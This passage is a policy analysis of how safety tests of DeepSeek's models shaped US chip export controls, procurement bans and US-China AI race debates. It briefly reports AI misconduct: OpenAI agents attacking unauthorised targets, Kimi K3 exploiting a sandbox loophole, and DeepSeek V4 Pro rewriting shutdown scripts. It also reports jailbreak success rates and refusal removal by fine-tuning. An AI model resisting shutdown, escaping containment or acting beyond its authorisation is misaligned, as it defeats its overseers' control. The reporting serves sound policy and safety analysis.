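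## How safety findings entered US export-control and procurement debates

Safety findings can influence US policy even if DeepSeek doesn't act on them. When R1 came out, the US government already controlled which chips Chinese companies could buy and which software federal employees could use. Advocates of tighter rules could cite R1's weak refusals of harmful requests, but they also had complaints about how DeepSeek got its chips, whether it had copied American models' outputs, where it sent users' data, and what it censored. Which of these complaints they cited shows how much the safety tests mattered.

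### Amodei's case for chip controls

In January 2025 many commentators took R1 as a sign that US chip controls had failed, because DeepSeek seemed to have needed so few chips to build it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls now mattered more. He wrote that AI companies spend any saving from cheaper training on building smarter models, so greater efficiency doesn't reduce their demand for chips.

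DeepSeek's low costs didn't surprise him either. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about four each year. He also judged DeepSeek's V3 to be behind the best American models by a factor of about two on the same scale. He would therefore have expected V3 to cost about an eighth as much as American models developed a year earlier, even if DeepSeek had done nothing unusual.

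Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have those chips. If Chinese companies had them too, China might put more of its AI to military use and take a commanding lead. Otherwise, the US and its allies would lead, at least for a while. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, some of them probably smuggled, but Amodei thought that smugglers could not hide purchases of $10 billion or more, so well-enforced controls would determine which outcome occurred.

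Amodei's argument in the essay doesn't depend on how safe DeepSeek's models are. He cited no safety test, took no position on whether DeepSeek had copied American models, and wrote that he didn't see the company as an adversary.

Amodei made his safety claim in a February interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. When the host asked whether he had anything to say to DeepSeek, he answered that its model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" at withholding information about biological weapons that people can't easily find on Google or in textbooks. He said the model had no blocks at all against producing such information, but he gave no score. He added that he didn't think current models were "literally dangerous", though they might become so later that year or the next. He offered his comments as advice and said he would be happy for DeepSeek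 to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

Earlier in the interview, Amodei had argued for chip controls partly on safety grounds, though he mainly discussed the safety of American models. If the US were two years ahead, he said, its companies could spend perhaps six months making their models safe and still lead. He also worried that China might build something unsafe if the two countries were evenly matched. He didn't connect this worry to the bioweapons result, which would have supported it.

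### From a refusal count to a chip recommendation

Anthropic connected safety findings to export controls in September 2025. Its co-founder Jack Clark had testified to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, a bipartisan committee that investigates competition with China. Representative Haley Stevens had then asked in writing how Congress could require or encourage safety evaluations of foreign AI systems.

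In *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) replied with the kind of figure Amodei had left out. Anthropic had asked DeepSeek's R1-0528 model 24 expert-level questions about turning biological agents into weapons. It refused 4, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. If the models were equally likely to refuse, gaps this large would occur by chance about 1.5% and 3% of the time (Fisher's exact test), so R1-0528 was probably more willing to help.

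In the same figures, the Claude models let about half of the questions through. Stevens had written that models like Claude "consistently refuse" such requests, and Clark didn't correct this in his answer. He acknowledged that DeepSeek's R1 models had no abilities that would create "materially new" national security risks.

In response to Stevens's question about evaluations, Clark first recommended keeping DeepSeek from getting the infrastructure it would need to overtake American developers. He then asked Congress to strengthen CAISI's testing of foreign models. In another answer, he opposed sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to stay within US export limits. The H20 is good at inference, the running of a trained model to answer users, and Clark wrote that Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth in the first quarter of 2025. He also called for better enforcement against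 smuggling, citing a $390 million case in Singapore that he linked to DeepSeek.

This is the most direct link between a refusal test and chip policy in the American debate, but most of Clark's reasons for chip controls concerned competition. He noted that DeepSeek's founder had complained of needing up to four times as much computing power as American laboratories, and he took the company's delay in releasing a new model as a sign that the controls were working. The refusal count showed that R1-0528 had weak safeguards, but it couldn't show that fewer chips would make the next model safer or less harmful.

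### The House committee's report

The House Select Committee on the CCP had published its own investigation, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, in April 2025. The executive summary lists four findings: DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China, slanted its answers to suit the Communist Party, very probably copied American models through distillation, and appeared to use tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips. None of the four concerns whether a model would help with crimes or weapons, although Cisco's test had been in the news less than three months earlier.

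Safeguards did come up in other contexts. According to CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities*, OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around the guardrails on OpenAI's models to extract their reasoning. BusinessNow.mt quotes a sentence in which the committee credited American companies with safeguards against "genuinely harmful content" and then accused DeepSeek of suppressing discussion of democracy and Taiwan. A jailbreak test could have supported the claim about American safeguards, but the committee was making a point about censorship.

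The evidence for the four findings varied in strength. American companies told the committee that DeepSeek staff had used aliases to buy dozens of accounts for their models. As evidence of data transfers, the committee cited DeepSeek's connections with China Mobile, which the US government has designated a Chinese military company, but it conceded that the extent of the transfers was unconfirmed.

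The committee recommended tighter export controls, more money for the office that enforces them, and a ban on federal agencies buying or using Chinese models. Gizmodo reported that the ban would also cover contractors.

The Commerce Department had already imposed that month's licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip when the House Select Committee's report on DeepSeek came out, so the report should not be credited with the restriction. *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025) discusses the report alongside the requirement, which Nvidia expected to cost it $5.5 billion. Three months later, the administration told Nvidia that it could resume H20 shipments, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher). President Trump was less alarmed about DeepSeek than the committee was, and had called the company's progress a "good" thing (Claims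 Journal, 2025).

### Bans on government use

Governments could change procurement rules much faster than chip export controls, and several blocked DeepSeek's app from official devices within weeks of R1's release, mostly because of concerns about data. By June 2025, some US federal agencies and several states had such bans, according to SecurityWeek.

That month the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in the House, and Rick Scott and Gary Peters introduced it in the Senate. Engineering Review reports that the bill would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI developed in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A federal council would identify which systems the ban covers, and agencies could make exceptions for research and counterterrorism.

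The bill allows or excludes models by country of origin, regardless of whether they refuse harmful requests. This rule is easy to administer, and it makes some sense if the concern is that Beijing can compel a company to hand over data. It makes little sense as a response to jailbreak tests, because DeepSeek could not get off the list by fixing its models. Data and geopolitics were also the reported reasons for the October 2026 ban covering federal agencies' systems.

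Policy analysts passed the jailbreak results on to Washington readers, sometimes inaccurately. In its early 2025 analysis, CSIS, a Washington think tank, cited Cisco's test and wrote that GPT-4o had blocked 86% of harmful prompts and Gemini 64%. Those numbers were the success rates of Cisco's attack. GPT-4o had blocked 14% and Gemini 36%, so CSIS's figure for GPT-4o was about six times the correct one.

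CSIS also wrote that DeepSeek was 11 times more likely to be exploited by cybercriminals than "other AI models". The figure apparently came from Enkrypt AI, which compared R1 only with OpenAI's o1. Cisco's table showed that most of the American models in its test failed more than half the time, but someone who relied on the CSIS analysis would have thought that weak safeguards were a Chinese problem.

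### "Dangerous and shortsighted"

Commerce Secretary Lutnick was the most senior official to use a safety evaluation against DeepSeek. When CAISI released its results in September 2025, he said they showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

In his statement, Lutnick based his conclusion about whose AI to use on DeepSeek "trailing far behind" American AI. He described this weakness as more than technical, but he didn't mention jailbreaks, hijacking or any other particular test. The agency's announcement did list security flaws and censorship as possible risks, so safety tests were among the grounds, but Lutnick put American dominance first. He said nothing about chips. CAISI had reason to be concerned about use, because it found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January.

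Lutnick described DeepSeek as a distant competitor, which does not fit well with the House committee's account. The committee opened its summary with an unnamed American AI executive's estimate that the US lead was closer to three months than 18. Each description suited the policy favoured by the side that gave it, since a close competitor gave officials more reason to restrict its access to chips, while a distant one gave American buyers less reason to choose it.

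The table shows the grounds in each case. For the October 2026 ban it relies on the reported reasons.

| Statement or decision | Access to chips | Copying | Data | Censorship or slant | Weak refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, January 2025 | Main ground | No position | No | No | No |
| ChinaTalk interview, February 2025 | Yes | No position | No | No | Only as advice to DeepSeek |
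| House Select Committee on the CCP, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not among its four findings |
| Clark's answers, September 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| CAISI announcement with Lutnick's statement, September 2025 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on federal systems, October 2026 | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Accusations of copying became more prominent in 2026. In February OpenAI sent the House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of "distillation attacks". Yusuf Mahmood cited the memo in written testimony to the committee in April, describing distillation as a way to build nearly frontier-level models without costly innovation. This complaint is about lost American property, and DeepSeek could resolve it without making its models harder to jailbreak.

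### Chip controls in December 2026

After CAISI's evaluation, the US loosened its chip controls and then tightened them. The official documents do not cite Chinese models' behavior as a reason for either change.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers and pay 25% of the proceeds to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). This loosening came less than three months after CAISI published its jailbreak results for DeepSeek, which suggests that safety tests were not driving chip policy.

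The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. The bureau, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had previously presumed that it would deny licences for such chips. Now it would consider applications for the H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case, under several conditions:

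- The exporter has to show that American customers won't wait longer for their orders.
- Shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half of the volume that the exporter has shipped to customers for use in the US.
- The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.
- An independent American laboratory has to test the goods before they leave the country.

The laboratory tests the chips to confirm that they are no faster than the exporter claims. None of the conditions concerns the buyer's AI models, so a Chinese company faces the same review whether or not its models explain how to make a weapon.

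The US government tightened export controls by targeting loopholes. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that they also need a licence to supply a Chinese company's foreign offices and subsidiaries. In November the government went further and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to computing power rented from data centres abroad.

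Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that, since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre they know provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the US measure of a chip's computing power. The January rule covers chips of up to 21,000 units, and about 570 chips at that limit would reach the threshold. Data centres that already serve such companies above this level have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

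According to its summary, the Department of Commerce's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* is meant to prevent Chinese companies from using American chips to train advanced models. The summary doesn't mention those models' safeguards. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, are exempt because they pose less of a threat. The department is evidently willing to distinguish between uses of a chip, but it hasn't made a developer's safety practices a criterion.

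The timing also suggests that safety tests did not prompt the rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned in November and was then reinstated. ABC News reported that senators questioned him on 3 December about the smuggling of chips into China and his affair with a suspected Chinese spy.

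By then Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China despite having US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Chinese developers were therefore legally allowed to get the company's chips but had little chance of buying new ones directly.

### Do weak safeguards justify withholding chips?

Clark's answer to Stevens implies an argument he didn't spell out. A developer with weak safeguards will release models that help with dangerous requests, and as the models improve, that help will eventually be enough to cause mass harm. Better models require more chips, which the US can restrict, even though it can't order DeepSeek to test a model or keep the weights private. By withholding chips, it can delay the release of a dangerous model that anyone can download and that readily complies with harmful requests.

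Unlike public criticism, this argument works even if DeepSeek ignores it. Delay is worth more for open-weight models than for closed ones because nobody can recall open weights once they are released. The argument's first step is well supported, since several independent testers found DeepSeek's refusals easy to defeat.

The later steps are less certain. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in May 2026, and the controls can account for only part of that gap, so the delay they cause is probably a matter of months. The delay reduces harm only if governments and companies use the time to prepare. The argument is also stronger for some chips than for others. Restricting the chips that DeepSeek uses to serve its own customers does not stop a criminal who downloads its weights and runs them on hardware outside China. Inference chips such as the H20 matter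 for misuse mainly because developers can also use them for part of a reasoning model's training, as Amodei suspected DeepSeek had done with R1.

One objection is that chip controls don't improve safeguards. DeepSeek released V4 Pro after more than three years of controls, and an old public jailbreak still worked on it. Scarce chips could make safeguards worse by leaving less computing power for safety training.

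A supporter of export controls can reply that their purpose is to slow the development of dangerous capabilities, regardless of how well a model refuses harmful requests. That position is reasonable, but it makes the refusal tests almost irrelevant. FAR.AI showed that anyone with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away, so the same reasoning would apply to Meta and to a Chinese developer whose models reliably refuse harmful requests. The argument is then about powerful open-weight models, and Clark's count of 4 refusals in 24 adds little to it.

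Chip controls may also weaken a developer's reason to cooperate. The incentive that they give DeepSeek to improve its safeguards is roughly

value of the chips × [P(licence if safeguards are strong) − P(licence if safeguards are weak)].

Under the January 2026 conditions, the two probabilities are the same, so there is no incentive, however valuable the chips are. DeepSeek might also become warier of foreign testers if it expects their findings to be used to argue for sanctions, although there is no direct evidence that this has happened.

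The US could give developers an incentive to improve safety by offering export licences to those that pass safety tests. If the tests were reliable, this should appeal to an official who wants controls only to prevent catastrophic misuse. But Amodei's argument rules it out, because he wants to keep millions of chips from China for military reasons, and a Chinese company with excellent safeguards would be just as useful to the Chinese army. Clark comes a little closer to a bargain when he argues that controls strengthen America's position in negotiating international AI norms, but he doesn't say what the US should offer in return.

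The speakers' commercial interests are another reason for caution. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with DeepSeek, and OpenAI supplied the House committee with much of its evidence on copying. Clark urged Congress to hold DeepSeek back, and in the same set of answers he asked for faster government purchasing of American AI and mentioned that all 18 US intelligence agencies used Anthropic's Claude Gov models. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summarised Amodei's essay as a preference for American-owned over Chinese-owned all-powerful AI.

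Opponents of the controls have interests too. Nvidia earns money from the chips it sells, and under Trump's H200 arrangement the US government would take a quarter of the proceeds. Huang and Amodei have argued publicly about Amodei's motives, and Fortune (2025) described an emotional interview in which Amodei defended himself.

Although Anthropic is an interested party, its claim that DeepSeek's models refused too little is well supported, because testers with no stake in chip sales found much the same thing. The claim that the US should therefore withhold chips is harder to check, because it depends on forecasts about Chinese military power and the value of a few months' delay, which jailbreak tests can't verify.

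## Whether criticism of Chinese developers strengthens the case for a race

Safety findings about DeepSeek could also change what American developers do. A politician who reads that Chinese companies release dangerous models might conclude that American companies can't afford to slow down. This worry is an argument in three steps:

1. Reports of reckless Chinese developers make a Chinese lead in AI look more dangerous.
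2. People who fear a Chinese lead are less willing to restrain American developers.
3. American companies then develop AI faster, which raises the risk for everyone.

If all three steps hold, even an accurate report on DeepSeek could do more harm than good, unless it led to a fix whose benefits outweighed the harm from faster development.

### Do safety failures make a Chinese lead look more dangerous?

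In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive linked criticism of Chinese developers to the case for a race in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that mainly argued for slowing AI development (Amodei, 2026). Amodei wrote that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" (quoted in *The Race to What?*, Bauschard, 2026). Alignment risks are the dangers of AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

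In the same sentence, Amodei added that if the Chinese projects avoided those risks, they could still dominate democracies militarily. He therefore considers a Chinese lead dangerous even if Chinese developers are careful and DeepSeek's test results are perfect. Anthropic's concern when it set out two scenarios for 2028 in May 2026 didn't depend on weak safeguards either. It focused on the Chinese Communist Party because it thought no other regime was as able to use advanced AI to cement authoritarian rule.

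President Trump's version of the race narrative is simpler. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump played down calls for a slowdown, said the US was ahead of China and added that "whoever wins AI, wins". Someone who believes this will want to beat a careful Chinese developer as much as a reckless one.

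Safety tests probably make a Chinese lead look somewhat worse, but they are not the main reason people fear it. The House committee was alarmed even though none of its four findings against DeepSeek in 2025 concerned weak refusals.

### Does fear of China weaken restraint at home?

Amodei shows that someone can fear a Chinese lead and still want American companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed with his call to do so. But Amodei's fear of China limits how much of a slowdown he would support. As Bauschard summarises the essay, democracies can slow down by no more than their lead, or Chinese projects could overtake them.

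In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Chhabra of Anthropic puts the American lead at six to nine months. Amodei hopes for "even an extra year or two" to work on alignment. Even if American companies gave up their whole lead, they would be 3 to 18 months short of that, and getting the remaining time would require China to slow down by that much too. Amodei's plan accordingly ends with an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

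The calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their pace while American companies slowed down. Chhabra gives a reason to doubt this, estimating that the lead would be about 18 months if Chinese companies weren't distilling American models. If they rely on American models that heavily, an American slowdown would slow them too, so it could last longer than Amodei's rule suggests.

Others cite China to argue against any slowdown. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues instead from Chinese open-weight models. He told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to stop criminals elsewhere from getting similar abilities. This argument draws directly on safety testers' findings, because a criminal would choose a downloadable model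 with weak refusals.

American politicians have shown little interest in restraint. When Amodei wrote to Congress again around the beginning of December, his proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. This is hard to attribute to fear of China, let alone to jailbreak tests. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026), so he would have little reason to slow down even without a Chinese competitor. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who sells chips to the companies in question, opposes new safety laws because he thinks safety and speed do not conflict.

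Concern about China also led some Americans to call for cooperation. Representative Ro Khanna asked Chinese laboratories in September to help slow the development of the most advanced models. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) acknowledges the objection that "the Chinese won't pause" but argues that the administration has to try discussing a pause with them.

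These statements show who uses the argument, but not how many people it persuades. Researchers could measure that by showing the same jailbreak result to three randomly assigned groups. They would describe it to one group as the failure of a Chinese model, to another as the failure of an open-weight model, and to the third alongside an American model's similar score. They would then ask everyone whether American companies should slow down. If the group told about a Chinese model were the least likely to say yes, critics would have a good reason to change how they write.

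### Would faster American development be more dangerous for everyone?

Amodei thinks so, for two reasons. The first is that AI has begun to help build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he fears that this could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second is the Hugging Face break-in of summer 2026, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

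These risks arose in American companies. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. His remark about risks that US companies are "carefully preventing" therefore looks too generous.

A supporter of the race could reply that speed reduces risk if it keeps the more careful developers in front. In his 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that export controls and his worries about racing "aren't really opposed", since a large lead gives the leader time for safety work. But several American companies have since weakened or dropped promises to pause near dangerous limits, so it is far from certain that they would use a longer lead for safety work.

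Winning the race may also matter less than its supporters think. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, points out that electricity took decades to transform armies, mostly through communication, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. If AI spreads in the same way, a lead of a few months will not decide a war. It acknowledges that AI could be different, especially if it speeds up its own development.

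Bauschard, citing a 2025 report by FP Analytics, warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI projects if it believed that American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage. A large lead would then make the US less safe for a while. Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself in his essay by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that if China won, its AI would be an obedient weapon.

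Faster development therefore seems dangerous, at least if Amodei is right about recursive self-improvement. But the claim that criticism of Chinese developers causes much of the acceleration is weak.

### How Beijing and Chinese industry responded

Two days after Amodei's essay, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The essay was easy to read this way because Amodei also used it to ask Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

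*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports what three Chinese researchers told the Global Times. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms policy commentator, said that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that describing AI as decisive for national security turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure".

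Stan also reports that the commerce ministry called the essay proof of American "technological hegemony". Chen and Li had reported that the ministry used the same phrase to answer accusations of copying, so the ministry may not have been talking about Amodei.

The complaint about mixed motives is fair, and people outside China share it. In an interview with the Associated Press, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the US also restricted China's access to computing power. But mixed motives don't make a warning false, and none of these replies shows that a group of AI agents couldn't do what Amodei fears.

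On 17 September, Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that American companies might see dangers that Chinese companies could not yet see, because the Americans had far more computing power. Chinese developers, he said, "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too. *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Huawei itself published the exchange on 5 October, which suggests the remarks were deliberate.

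*‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) notes that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab partly agrees. She thinks people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster and closer to the frontier. That is a good reason for Chinese developers to ask American developers what they have seen, but it hardly justifies building the same dangerous systems to find out.

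Some of the warning signs have already appeared in China. Thorbecke reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it during a security test. DeepSeek's V4 Pro sometimes rewrote shutdown scripts in Concordia AI's tests. Xu also has a commercial interest in speed. Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the equipment needed to train advanced models, and it can't make enough to meet demand, as Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026) explains. But Xu added that developers had to balance progress against risk.

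Official statements are a poor guide to what people in China think about AI risk. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that when Amodei published an earlier essay on the subject in January 2026, a popular WeChat account called AI Era earnestly summarized it the next day and described him as "gentle and elegant". The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, has called for faster work on managing AI security risks. Huang's claim that nobody in China talks about AI doom is therefore an exaggeration.

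### Replies to the worry

Critics of Chinese developers would achieve little by keeping quiet in response to this worry. Politicians who favour confrontation with China would still have complaints about data, censorship, copying and military power. They would also keep making claims about safety, and there would be fewer careful measurements to check those claims against. In 2025, CSIS reported Cisco's figures the wrong way round, and readers could discover the mistake only because Cisco had published its results.

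Comparing Chinese and American developers accurately can even weaken the case for a race, by showing that the two countries share a problem. Thorbecke discusses the sandbox incident involving Moonshot's Kimi K3 alongside OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Readers who know only about the Moonshot incident may want the US to win sooner, but knowing about both may make them doubt that an American victory would solve the problem.

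This reply is limited because an accurate comparison will also show when American models do better on a test, as CAISI's did in 2025. Publishing only the comparisons that make the countries look alike is as selective as leaving out Llama's 96%.

Thorbecke offers another reply, to Americans who argue that the US can't regulate AI because China won't. China already has burdensome AI rules, the columnist writes, so American lawmakers can no longer use it as an excuse for doing nothing. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) adds that Chinese research on loss of control is "punching holes" in the same excuse.

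Pointing to China's AI rules counters the claim that it has none, but is a weaker response to the claim that China will overtake the US. Many of the rules concern political content and labelling, which need not slow a developer down much. Showing that restraint is safe for the US would require evidence that Chinese rules delay dangerous models, or that Beijing would agree to delay them. The talks between the two governments in late 2026 gave some indication of whether Beijing would agree to this.

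### The talks of September and November 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, about two weeks after US agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

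The agreement had little substance. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still called it AI. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump intended to leave American regulation "exactly where it is".

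Before the summit, the Center for American Progress had proposed an emergency line, which the leaders broadly agreed to. It had also proposed that the two governments define the kind of threat that would require a slowdown, compare how each was using tests and restrictions, and declare research on controlling AI a public good. The published texts on AI contain no such definition or declaration.

The leaders met again in November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Thorbecke writes that China mentioned AI in one line of its official account, where it called for better communication and for keeping the technology "always under human control". Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, which Thorbecke considers the lowest imaginable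 bar. The same month, the US restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.

Concern about safety can evidently support both cooperation and rivalry, at least when cooperating requires little of either side. Neither government had to slow any project to set up a channel, and rivals benefit from being able to explain an accident before the other side mistakes it for an attack. Agreeing on a channel is also easier than agreeing on a shared standard for refusals, because both leaders say they want humans to stay in control.

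A joint slowdown would be much harder. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib wants the US to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a deal that binds both countries. On this view, rivalry could produce cooperation only if the US were willing to ease the pressure in return. Amodei wants to keep the American lead, which would leave the US with much less to offer.

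Hostile criticism could damage even the modest arrangements. An incident channel works only if governments and companies admit that something has gone wrong. A Chinese developer has good reason to stay silent if it expects a congressional report to cite its admission as proof of recklessness. American companies would have the same reason if Beijing used their admissions this way.

### Wording that changes the effect

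Anthropic's statements to Congress show how much the framing can vary. In June 2025, Clark (2025) told the House committee that tests of DeepSeek's models "as well as our own models" showed why developers of the most advanced AI should be transparent, a lesson that applied to every developer. His later written answers gave better evidence, with refusal counts for Claude next to DeepSeek's, but his first recommendation in them was to hold DeepSeek back.

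A critic who wants safer models can usually choose wording that is at least as accurate and less useful to supporters of a race:

| Wording that suggests a race | Wording that describes the problem |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek failed every safety test. | Cisco's attack worked on all 50 requests with R1 and on 48 with Llama, an American model. |
| Chinese AI is easy to misuse. | Anyone can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, wherever its developer is based. |
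| China will take risks that American companies avoid. | Models from OpenAI and Moonshot have both got around the limits of a security test. |

Critics can also name the company and the version they tested. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted attacks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but the term "Chinese AI" suggests that all the developers behave alike. Naming the version also lets the developer know what to fix and lets readers see when the result is out of date.

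In CAISI's 2025 test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 was far easier to jailbreak than the American models. A report that played down this gap to avoid offending Beijing would mislead the people who use DeepSeek. A critic can report the gap in full and still point to GLM-5.2 as a sign that DeepSeek could narrow it with better training.

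## How safety norms reach developers from inside China

The Chinese authorities can keep a chatbot from the Chinese public until its developer changes it, which gives them more power over DeepSeek than any Western critic has. China's standards bodies, industry groups and private testers can't do that, but DeepSeek has less reason to suspect that they want it to fail. A finding that DeepSeek would ignore from CAISI might therefore still reach the company through one of them, though someone in China first has to take it up and may change its meaning.

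### What Chinese law requires

The Carnegie Endowment (2023) identified three Chinese regulations as the most concrete: one on recommendation algorithms (2021), one on synthetic content such as deepfakes (2022), and one on generative AI, then a draft. Information control was a central goal of all three. The final rules on generative AI, released in July 2023, were narrower than the draft. According to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, a model's output had to comply with China's information controls only if the general public could see it. This gives DeepSeek a strong reason to control what its app tells people in China, but little reason to worry about how people abroad use its weights.

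Separate rules on ethics review took effect in December 2023. Organisations that do sensitive research, including some AI research, must set up an ethics committee. They do the first review themselves, and outside experts must review certain projects a second time. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, said in an interview that Chinese rules for the most advanced models don't require regular red-teaming, meaning tests that attack the model. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* quotes her as saying that they rely mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". DeepSeek could apparently follow these rules without trying the jailbreaks that FAR.AI used on V4 Pro.

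Chinese regulators act more firmly when they see harm to the Chinese public. They banned AI partners for minors (Concordia AI, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*) while standards for AI agents were mostly still proposals. They have also let developers publish the weights of powerful models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. By late October 2026 China had its own AI export controls, but a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described them as "not the end of open weight".

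### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese officials deal with catastrophic risk mostly through guidance. TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The committee works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that Alibaba and Huawei contributed to version 2.0. Some of the companies that will have to follow the resulting standards therefore also help to shape them.

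Version 2.0, from September 2025, contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. TC260 warned that such models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It also warned that terrorists might learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI, and that people might lose control of advanced systems. It recommended keeping sensitive weapons material out of training data and building in circuit breakers for extreme situations. The only advice Sheehan and Singer found on open weights was a call for better assessment of how flaws spread from a base model to the models built on it.

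The framework's recommendations can become requirements in stages. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer think China is likely to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the US does.

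Labelling was probably an easy case, since it also helps the government control information. Standards for agents are further behind. Concordia AI describes an official report that proposed eight such standards and prioritised six for the next one to two years. The report dealt mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools.

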